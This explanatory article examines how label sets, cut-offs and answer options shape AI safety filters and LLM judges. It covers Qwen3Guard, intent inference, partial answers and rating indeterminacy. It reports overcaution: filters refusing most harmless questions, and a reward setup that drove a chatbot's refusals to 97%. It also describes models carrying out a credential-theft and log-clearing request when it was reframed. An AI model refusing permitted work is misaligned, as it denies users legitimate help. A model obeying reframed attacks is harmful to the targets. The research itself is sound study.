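Even with a complete list of options, a small error can change whether a filter blocks a message. Suppose the filter's cut-off is a 50% probability of being malicious, and a message is at 45%. Its log-odds are ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. In Jev, adding one option typically caused a shift of about 0.3 nats on topics unrelated to harm. An upward shift of that size would raise the message's log-odds to 0.10, a probability of about 52%, and the filter would block it.

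A shift of this size can move a message across a 50% cut-off only if the message's probability starts between 43% and 57%. Mistakes so close to the cut-off also carry a small penalty on average. If both errors carry a penalty of 1 point, the expected penalty in this example is 0.55 points for blocking the message and 0.45 for answering it. The badly chosen contrast option in the phone example led to a penalty five times as large per message. But if adding an option shifts most messages in the same direction, it changes the company's policy without anyone deciding to change it. Raising every message's log-odds by 0.3 nats has the same effect as treating a miss as 1.35 times as bad as before.

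Messages near a classifier's cut-off are often difficult to judge. To find hard cases for human annotators, *Paved with True Intents* selected prompts that a group of classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. The original dataset marked 70% of these prompts as adversarial, meaning written to mislead a model.

### Labels between "safe" and "unsafe"

Many filters return only "safe" or "unsafe". Others have labels in between, which can mean quite different things.

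Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, had 12 annotators label 34,248 prompts and conversations to train filters. The annotators could mark ambiguous cases "Needs Caution" instead of unsafe. An operator can treat that label as a reason to block or as permission to answer. The researchers then reduced the annotations to "safe" or "unsafe" by majority vote, so the classifier they trained can't mark a case as ambiguous. Annotators agreed with one another about 74% of the time.

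Annotators could also choose "Other" and describe a harm missing from the list of categories. Ghosh and colleagues used these descriptions to create nine more categories, including fraud, malware and manipulation. Adding them to the classifier's instructions helped it separate safe from unsafe messages more accurately. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the test set, which contained many harms of the new kinds. This is fairly close to a test of how answer options affect judgments, since a longer list of harms changed a verdict about safety. However, the longer list also changed what "unsafe" covered, so a different verdict could be correct under each list.

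The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents filters with a "controversial" label, between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on context or that companies' rules might treat differently. To find examples, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label where the two disagreed.

A request can therefore be "controversial" even when its purpose is clear. An adult who asks for a sexually explicit story has an obvious purpose, but companies disagree about whether a chatbot should write one. The method also shows that a filter has a cut-off even if it returns only a label. Doubling the share of safe training examples led the model to relabel some borderline messages as safe.

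The table shows the largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 scores on user messages when the team counted "controversial" each way. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were harmful with the share of harmful messages that the filter flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test collection | "Controversial" counted as unsafe | "Controversial" counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
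| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Whether the strict or lenient count works better depends on how strictly people labelled each collection. The difference can be much larger than in the table. On toxic prompts in 30 less widely tested languages, the average score was 83.9 with the strict count and 43.9 with the lenient one. The scores were much closer when the filter judged chatbots' answers. The team suggests that some collections were labelled to block risky requests at the start, while others were labelled to allow them and rely on the chatbot to answer safely.

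The team also trained a smaller model with and without the middle label. On ToxicChat, the two-label version had an F1 score of 71.1, while the three-label version scored 66.2 with the strict count and 80.9 with the lenient one. On Aegis, the two-label version scored 86.1, and the three-label version scored 90.9 with the strict count and 75.3 with the lenient one. The two-label filter was fixed at one compromise between strict and lenient policies, whereas the third label let an operator choose between them. This experiment is closer than any of the abstention experiments to adding "unclear" to a real safety filter, but it involved retraining the model, and F1 scores can't show whether the relative odds of "safe" and "unsafe" changed.

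An operator who knows the company's policy can benefit from this choice, but it also inflates the filter's scores in comparisons. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an average of 90.0 for the largest model on seven English collections, using whichever count scored better on each. If either count is used for all seven, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older filter with two labels.

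How developers count the middle label can also affect a chatbot they train with the filter. In one experiment, the Qwen Team rewarded a small chatbot only when the filter labelled its output safe, so "controversial" counted as a failure. The chatbot's refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%. With another reward that also favoured helpful answers and penalised refusals, the rate was 5%, and a separate model rated 87% of the chatbot's responses safe, compared with 48% before training. The extra terms in the reward probably explain most of the difference in refusals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the middle label.

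### Labels that name an action

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, replaced descriptions of harm with four actions, for a filter that reads text and images.

| Action | When the filter should choose it |
|---|---|
| Allow | The rules permit ordinary help |
| Warn | Help is acceptable with a warning or restriction |
| Review | A fact that decides whether to help is missing, or a rule requires a check |
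| Refuse | A rule prohibits the help |

In the researchers' example, a user asks where the lift is, and the photograph shows a fire. The filter should choose "warn", because the danger is visible and the user needs a safe way out. If the assistant is about to recommend a fire extinguisher whose label is illegible, the filter should choose "review", because somebody must first find out what kind it is. A two-label filter could call both cases unsafe, which would not distinguish a known danger from a missing fact. In their test set, 32% of requests belonged under "warn" or "review".

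In this system, annotators judged user intent separately. They recorded whether intent mattered, whether the input contained evidence about it, and whether it was malicious or evasive, and they could answer "uncertain" each time. For the phone question, they could record that intent matters but that the message gives no evidence of it, which a single "unclear" label would not show.

Two annotators working independently chose the same action 86% of the time. Training raised the filter's average F1 across the four actions by 31 points for requests and 29 points for answers. He and colleagues did not train a two-label version on the same data, so these gains could come from the training rather than from the four options.

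Action labels also hide a judgment about which is worse, refusing a harmless request or answering a malicious one. The label "refuse" already includes that judgment, so an operator who disagrees with it has to change the filter's rules. If the filter instead returns a 30% probability of malice, a bank and a children's app can set different cut-offs.

### Should a filter infer intent?

*Paved with True Intents* argues that a filter should work out what the user wants before it judges harm. The researchers trained models on 1,275 difficult prompts, each with a human-written sentence about the user's goal. In the main comparison, two versions of a Llama model both wrote a goal and then a label. The researchers rewarded one version only for the correct label, and the other also for describing the goal much as the human-written sentence did.

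| Test collection | Reward for the label | Reward for the label and the goal |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Average F1 | 0.818 | 0.836 |

(Here a perfect score is 1.)

The average was higher than that of any other system tested, including GPT-5.4 at 0.815. The largest gains were on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations, and on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Inferring the goal therefore seems most useful for avoiding false alarms. The same reward lowered the scores on two collections.

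These results are less informative about ambiguous requests. The annotators guessed each sender's goal from the prompt alone, so the models learned what readers infer rather than what senders wanted. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About 30% of the errors made by a simpler version of the filter persisted under every improved method, and many of these involved requests that, like the phone question, have both harmless and harmful uses.

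*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a refusal should depend on what the answer would do, because attackers can lie about their purpose. In its example, someone gives an AI agent the credentials for a company's cloud storage and asks it to find and download files with names such as "password", then clear the access logs. Three leading models refused this request when it had one introduction and carried out the same actions when it had another. Cybersecurity experts rated the request on five scales, ignoring its stated purpose.

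| Scale | What the experts rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm an attacker could do with the result | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer shows | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

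A company then writes a policy using these ratings. A very restrictive policy might allow a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The same wording can get different ratings as a task grows. Checking a company's code for security flaws contributes little to an attack, writing a program that exploits the flaws contributes much more, and finding targets and running the program against them is nearly a complete attack.

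The argument about lying is convincing for innocent explanations. A stated purpose changes the odds of malice only if harmless and malicious senders state it at different rates. If half of the 90 harmless people who ask the phone question add "it's my own phone", and half of the 10 thieves do too, the odds that someone who says so is a thief are still 1 to 9. An openly malicious introduction does change the odds, because few harmless people would falsely say they want to rob someone. Refusing after one is reasonable even if the technical content is the same.

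Honest explanations can also increase refusals. The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test with four models from Anthropic and Google. The models had to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, and some refused more often when the prompt mentioned safety research.

Linder and colleagues do not measure whether their policies reduce mistakes. Experts assigned all the ratings by hand, and their estimates of how often honest users make a given request varied with where they had worked. The framework also evaluates each message separately, so an attacker could split an attack into steps that each look harmless.

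The two positions disagree less than they appear to, because the cut-off formula needs both kinds of information. In terms of odds, a filter should block a message when

malicious senders / harmless senders > C(false alarm) / C(miss)

The left side depends on why people send the message, and the right side depends mostly on what the answer would let them do. The experts' ratings of offensive risk help estimate the cost of a miss, and their ratings of defensive benefit help estimate the cost of a false alarm. Their estimate of how often honest users ask for something is part of the left side. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a scale for how often attackers ask for it, because the ratio of attackers' requests to honest users' requests, which is the odds of malice, may matter more than either frequency alone. Even a policy based on content therefore depends on intent, but estimating how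 common malicious senders are doesn't require believing what any one sender says.

Content ratings may also depend on the options offered. The offensive risk scale has five levels, from "negligible or none" to "critical to catastrophic", and nobody appears to have tested whether adding or removing a level changes how the others are used.

### Partial answers

A chatbot can often give partial help instead of helping fully or refusing. For the phone question, it could explain that manufacturers help owners who can prove they bought the phone, without describing ways around the lock. That might be all a locked-out owner needs, and it is of little use to a thief.

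Zheng and colleagues tested how people react to answers ranging from a flat refusal to full help, using 20 of the messages they had collected. They assigned 480 participants harmless and malicious motives for sending the messages, and showed them answers that GPT-4o had written in advance. Partial answers gave general information without usable details or an explicit refusal. The participants rated 3,840 exchanges on measures such as helpfulness and frustration.

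Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been assigned. Partial answers lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, and also less than refusals that gave reasons or suggested another topic. Overall, the assigned motive had a negligible effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the answer matched the participant's expectations.

The researchers also gave nine models the messages with a harmless motive, a malicious motive or no motive. The models changed their answers to suit the motive but seldom gave partial answers, especially when the motive was malicious. Reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, often ranked partial answers last.

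Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals rather than detecting intent. Their evidence supports improving refusals more strongly than it supports giving intent detection a lower priority. The ratings measured how users felt, not whether an answer helped someone do harm, and people playing malicious users preferred to get what they asked for. The researchers also say that accurate intent detection would still help a lot by directing refusals at the right people. A partial answer that hides what it omits could also mislead a harmless user who needs the details.

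Partial answers make a precise probability less important. Suppose, as before, that the penalty is 1 point for refusing a harmless sender and 4 points for fully answering a malicious one. If the penalty for a partial answer is 0.4 points with a harmless sender and 1 point with a malicious one, the best action is a full answer when the probability of malice is below 12%, a partial answer from 12% to 38%, and a refusal above 38%. Overestimating a 10% probability as 15% would then give the sender a partial answer instead of a full one. If the only options were a full answer and a refusal, the cut-off would be 20%, and overestimating 18% as 23% would lead to a refusal.

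### Over-refusal in late 2026

Models that refuse dangerous requests at similar rates can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. *RefusalBench* tests models on questions about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous questions, but their refusal rates for harmless questions ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's main score is the refusal rate for dangerous questions minus the rate for harmless ones, so Grok scores at least 92 points and Kimi at most 9.

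When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it wrote that it had deliberately made its filters cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company expected to send some legitimate scientific and security work to a weaker model. Constantin reports that the filters initially caught almost all questions about biology.

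In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules for which biology content to allow. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The founder of a company that routes requests to different models told Axios that its customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

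The 85% counts all the questions passed on, not only the mistakes, so it doesn't show how many dangerous questions now get through. It also doesn't show that the list of options caused the original false alarms. Anthropic attributes them to deliberate caution, which fits the cut-off formula. The company's tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.01%, and a filter should block a question even if only one sender in 5,000 means harm. Such a filter would produce many false alarms even if its probabilities were perfect. The August change also altered the filter's rules, which is closer to redefining a label than to adding an option.

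The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, published on 1 December 2026, gives no evidence about option sets either. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, so a model that refuses everything can't get the top score. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without separate safety filters, so a difference between the two groups may not come from the models themselves.

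The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle the phone question.

Artificial Analysis's Decision Index includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when its options are reordered or reworded. Running the same test on harmless messages that a filter has blocked would show how many of those false alarms depend on the order or wording of the options. To measure the effect of the contrast option, testers would also have to change which alternatives are listed.

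## Language models as judges

Developers need to assess their chatbots' replies as well as users' requests, and few can pay people to read thousands of replies. Many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies or picks the better of two. Its verdicts can be used to rank models on a public leaderboard, replace human ratings during training, or decide which replies reach users. A company might use a judge to estimate how often its chatbot gives thieves useful help with the phone question.

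Before relying on a language model as a judge, a developer usually compares its labels with people's. Several people label each of a few hundred replies, and the developer treats the majority label as correct. The developer then scores each candidate model by the share of replies to which it gives the same label, and chooses the model with the highest score. The answer options therefore matter both in the question put to the model and in the question put to the people.

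### The options people had

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examined this procedure on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows that people and judges do not always choose from the same list of options. In the human data on toxic comments, one category combined "no" with "unsure". The judges could choose only "very toxic", "toxic" or "not toxic", with no option for "unsure".

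People had scored the news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers converted scores of 4 and 5 to a positive label and lower scores to a negative one, and asked the judges to choose between the two labels. A person who gave a summary 3 out of 5 for fluency may have thought it passable, but that score became "not fluent". A judge that labels the same summary "fluent" is marked wrong, even though the judge and the person may agree about the writing.

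Agreement between people and model judges can also depend on the scale when both use the same one. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected ratings from people and models on three scales and six benchmarks. Agreement between the two groups changed substantially with the scale, even when ratings within each group were consistent, and it was highest overall on a scale from 0 to 5. That scale isn't necessarily the most accurate, because a scale can raise agreement by hiding differences, as a scale with only one point would.

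### When both answers are reasonable

Suppose a chatbot writes "Nice parking, genius", and a rater has to say whether this is toxic. The message is rude if the chatbot is talking to a stranger, but ordinary teasing if the user asked for banter. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases like this, where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. In a forced-choice question, a rater who thinks more than one answer is reasonable still has to pick one.

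The researchers model this in two steps. Each rater first has an answer set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. With two options there are three possible sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. The rater then picks one answer from the set. If θ is the list of shares of raters with each answer set, F is a table of picking habits, and O is the list of shares giving each answer, then

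O = Fθ

For the two-option question, let f be the chance that a rater who finds both answers reasonable picks "toxic". The formula becomes

O(toxic) = θ(only toxic) + f × θ(both)

O(not toxic) = θ(only not toxic) + (1 − f) × θ(both)

The full model has another table for careless mistakes, which the examples here leave out. The invented figures below compare people with two judges. (A single judge can have shares like these because a developer can ask it the same question many times.)

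| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Both are reasonable | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Picks "toxic" when both are reasonable | 25% | 75% | – |
| Answers "toxic" in a forced choice | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Considers "toxic" reasonable | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Judge A gives exactly the same answer sets as people, but when it finds both answers reasonable and has to pick one, it usually picks "toxic", while people usually pick "not toxic". Its majority answer therefore disagrees with theirs. Judge B never rates both answers as reasonable, yet its forced choices match people's perfectly, so a developer who used the standard procedure would choose Judge B.

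This would be a mistake if the developer wanted to remove any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. People and Judge A put this reply at 70%, so it would be removed, but Judge B put it at 40%, which would let it through.

Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the problem. Three shares are unknown and only two are observed, so many sets of shares fit the same answers. Even if the developer knew that people pick "toxic" 25% of the time when both answers seem reasonable, the share of people who see both as reasonable could be anything from 0% to 80%, so the share who consider "toxic" reasonable could be anything from 40% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, answer sets cannot be recovered from forced choices alone unless each rater has exactly one reasonable answer.

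One extra number solves the two-option case. Let β be the chance that a rater who answered "not toxic" also considers "toxic" reasonable. The share who consider "toxic" reasonable is then

O(toxic) + β × O(not toxic)

In the example, 40% of people answer "toxic", and half of the 60% who answer "not toxic" also consider "toxic" reasonable. The share of people who consider "toxic" reasonable is therefore 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

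### How much worse the chosen judge can be

To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers asked commercial models each question ten times as a forced choice and ten times with an instruction to select every reasonable answer. The models differed widely in how they settled on one answer when more than one was reasonable. When a judge answered "not fluent" in the forced choice, the estimated chance that it would also select "fluent" as a reasonable answer ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge.

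The human data contained only forced choices, so people's answer sets were unknown. The researchers calculated what those sets would be under a range of β values similar to those they had measured in the judges. They then tested how well the judge with the best agreement score decided which texts to remove and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is.

In the published version, which covers nine judges, the standard procedure selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing answer sets, though the average loss was smaller. The researchers describe reversals in the ranking of judges as common, but in one task about whether a statement follows from a description, the same judge came first both on an ordinary agreement score and at estimating how common a property is.

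In the fluency task, by contrast, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In an example published with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under forced choice.

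These results are strong evidence that forced choice can lead a developer to select the wrong judge, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the human answer sets are assumptions. If people rarely see a second reasonable answer, forced choices can work nearly as well as answer sets, provided the developer compares how often people and the judge gave each answer instead of comparing majority labels. In the experiments, the best measure of this kind did almost as well as the answer-set method until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on majority labels did worse even when β was low.

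### Marking every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters always to choose it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Each of the three possibilities (only "yes" is reasonable, only "no" is, or both are) then has its own option, so a rater's choice shows which answers the rater considers reasonable. Without that instruction, raters may use "maybe" for different kinds of doubt, as models may do with "unclear".

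A single "maybe" works less well on a longer list because it does not show which answers a rater had in mind. The four explanations of the phone question, for example, allow 15 different sets of answers. For such lists, the researchers suggest letting people and judges mark every reasonable answer, then comparing how often each group marks each one. By this measure, Judge A would match people exactly in the invented example, and Judge B would not.

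A developer who already has forced-choice labels can still use them. The researchers found that about 100 ratings in which the same person answered in both formats were enough to estimate how people pick when forced to choose one option. The judge selected using those estimates was almost as good as one selected with complete information. However, their simulations assumed that β was the same for every text in a task. People who call a comment "not toxic" are probably more likely to think "toxic" is also reasonable for "Nice parking, genius" than for "Thank you for your help", so 100 ratings may be too few in practice.

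Marking several answers may take raters longer when the list is long, but it could be easier than a forced choice between "yes" and "no" because raters don't have to struggle to pick one.

A more serious problem for judgments of intent is that the method doesn't measure how likely each intent is. Theft is a reasonable explanation of the phone question even if only 10% of senders are thieves, so a careful rater would mark it along with the other three. If every rater did this, "theft" would score 100%. This score is the share of raters who consider theft possible, and a developer who used it as the probability of theft would block nearly everyone who asked. Answer sets can show whether a judge recognises the same possibilities as people, but the developer needs a separate estimate of their probabilities.

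### Picking a winner between similar replies

A judge can compare two replies and pick the better one, instead of labelling one reply at a time. The second reply then acts as a contrast option.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how stable such verdicts are. The study used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer on its own 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

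On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. Two runs disagree more often than this. If a judge prefers one answer 86% of the time and the other 14% of the time, two runs will give different verdicts 24% of the time. The rate also varied widely between pairs. About three in ten pairs got the same verdict every time, while for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of verdicts differed from the most common one. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because the study counted ties as a third verdict.

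When scored separately, the two answers to a question typically differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced comparison can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into verdicts that look decisive.

The instability supports this conclusion better than the small gaps do. A small difference can be real and easy to see side by side, and a judge that picks the same answer 50 times out of 50 may have found one. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but one model could write the better answer to some questions and the worse answer to others, and these differences would cancel out.

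The order of the two answers was random, but the study also uses "A" both for one particular answer and for whichever answer appeared first. Its figures therefore do not cleanly separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a position.

Scores have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a difference the judge has detected. Suppose a judge gives each of two replies a 60% probability of scoring 9, but puts the remaining 40% on 10 for the first reply and on 8 for the second. If the developer records only the most likely score, both replies get 9, although their average scores are 9.4 and 8.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using the average score consistently worked better than using the most likely one. A developer who sees two equal scores should therefore check the probabilities before deciding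 the replies are equally good.

Comparison is most useful when two replies differ in quality but the rating scale is too coarse to show it, or when the judge is poor at the task itself. A judge that cannot reliably tell whether a mathematical answer is correct may still pick the better of two answers more often than not, and many such verdicts can produce a good ranking of models. Comparison is least useful when two replies are about equally good and the judge has to name a winner. A clearly defined "tie" option then helps for the same reason that "maybe" helps in single ratings.

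Repeating the comparison shows which case applies. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 runs had a 95% chance, on average, of matching the majority of all 50, and the least stable questions needed 15 runs. Setting the judge to give its most likely answer every time reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. Repetition removes only random variation, not a consistent bias such as always choosing the longer reply.

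The answers in each pair were close in quality by design, so verdicts on more ordinary pairs are probably more stable. Both judges were also small models from the same company.

### Changing the opponent

A leaderboard may rank models by how often their replies beat those of the same baseline model. The order of two models can then reverse when the organisers choose a different baseline. The reversal is not necessarily an error, just as it is not necessarily an error when the thief in the example looks more or less likely depending on the alternative.

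Suppose a perfect judge scores the quality of Model A's replies as 9 on half the questions and 3 on the other half, and scores Model B's replies as 6 on every question.

| Quality of the baseline's replies | Model A wins | Model B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

Model A ranks first against the strong baseline and second against the weak one, even though the judge is right every time. Comparison with the strong baseline measures how often a model writes something excellent, while comparison with the weak one measures how often it writes something acceptable. How often a model is acceptable matters more for safety, because a chatbot that handles half of all ambiguous requests brilliantly and the other half dangerously is worse than one that handles them all adequately.

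A judge can also contradict itself by preferring a first reply to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A judge's underlying preferences cannot form such a loop under Luce's rule, which gives each reply a single strength. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for loops in judgments of summaries. Average violation rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one loop.

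Both figures can be true because several summaries of one document form many groups of three. Eight summaries form 56 groups, and if each group had an independent 1% chance of containing a loop, 43% of documents would have at least one. A loop may also come from random variation when replies are nearly equal, so it is evidence of inconsistent preferences only if it reappears when the comparisons are repeated.

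Even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't show whether a reply is safe enough to be acceptable. Asked which reply is less useful to a thief, a judge should prefer a flat refusal to the partial answer about proving ownership of the phone, and prefer that answer to full instructions for getting past the lock. To find out whether the partial answer is acceptable, a developer has to ask about it on its own, against a written policy.

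### Rewording the policy and skipping a criterion

Rewording the policy should not change the verdicts. When Yagubyan tried a second set of instructions with the same meaning on ten of the questions, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Some of these changes may be random, since each majority came from 20 runs and the verdicts on some pairs were nearly evenly split. The test also asked which answer was better, and a judge might be more consistent when it applies a safety rule.

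A developer can test this by writing the same rule in two ways, such as "block replies that help someone get into another person's phone without permission" and "allow replies unless they help someone get into another person's phone without permission". The developer should report results for clear and ambiguous cases separately. If the wording changes the verdict on a clear case, such as step-by-step instructions for a self-declared thief, the judge is unreliable. If it changes only the verdicts on borderline replies, the policy may not be detailed enough to settle them, and the developer may need to clarify it before looking for a better judge. In both cases, the change must be larger than the usual variation between runs.

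Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that they check one by one. Some criteria do not apply to every reply. For example, a judge cannot sensibly answer "Are the instructions for proving ownership correct?" if the chatbot refused to give instructions. A judge might find that a reply meets six of ten criteria, fails two, and cannot be assessed on the other two.

| What happens to the two criteria | Score |
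|---|---|
| The judge has to choose and answers "not met" | 60% |
| The judge answers "cannot assess", and the developer leaves them out | 75% |
| The judge has to choose and answers "met" | 80% |

The reply and the judge's opinion of it are the same in all three rows. A company comparing two rubric formats should therefore check whether both include "cannot assess" before attributing a difference in scores to anything else. It should also report how often the judge used that option, because a judge could raise a reply's score by declining to assess the criteria the reply fails.
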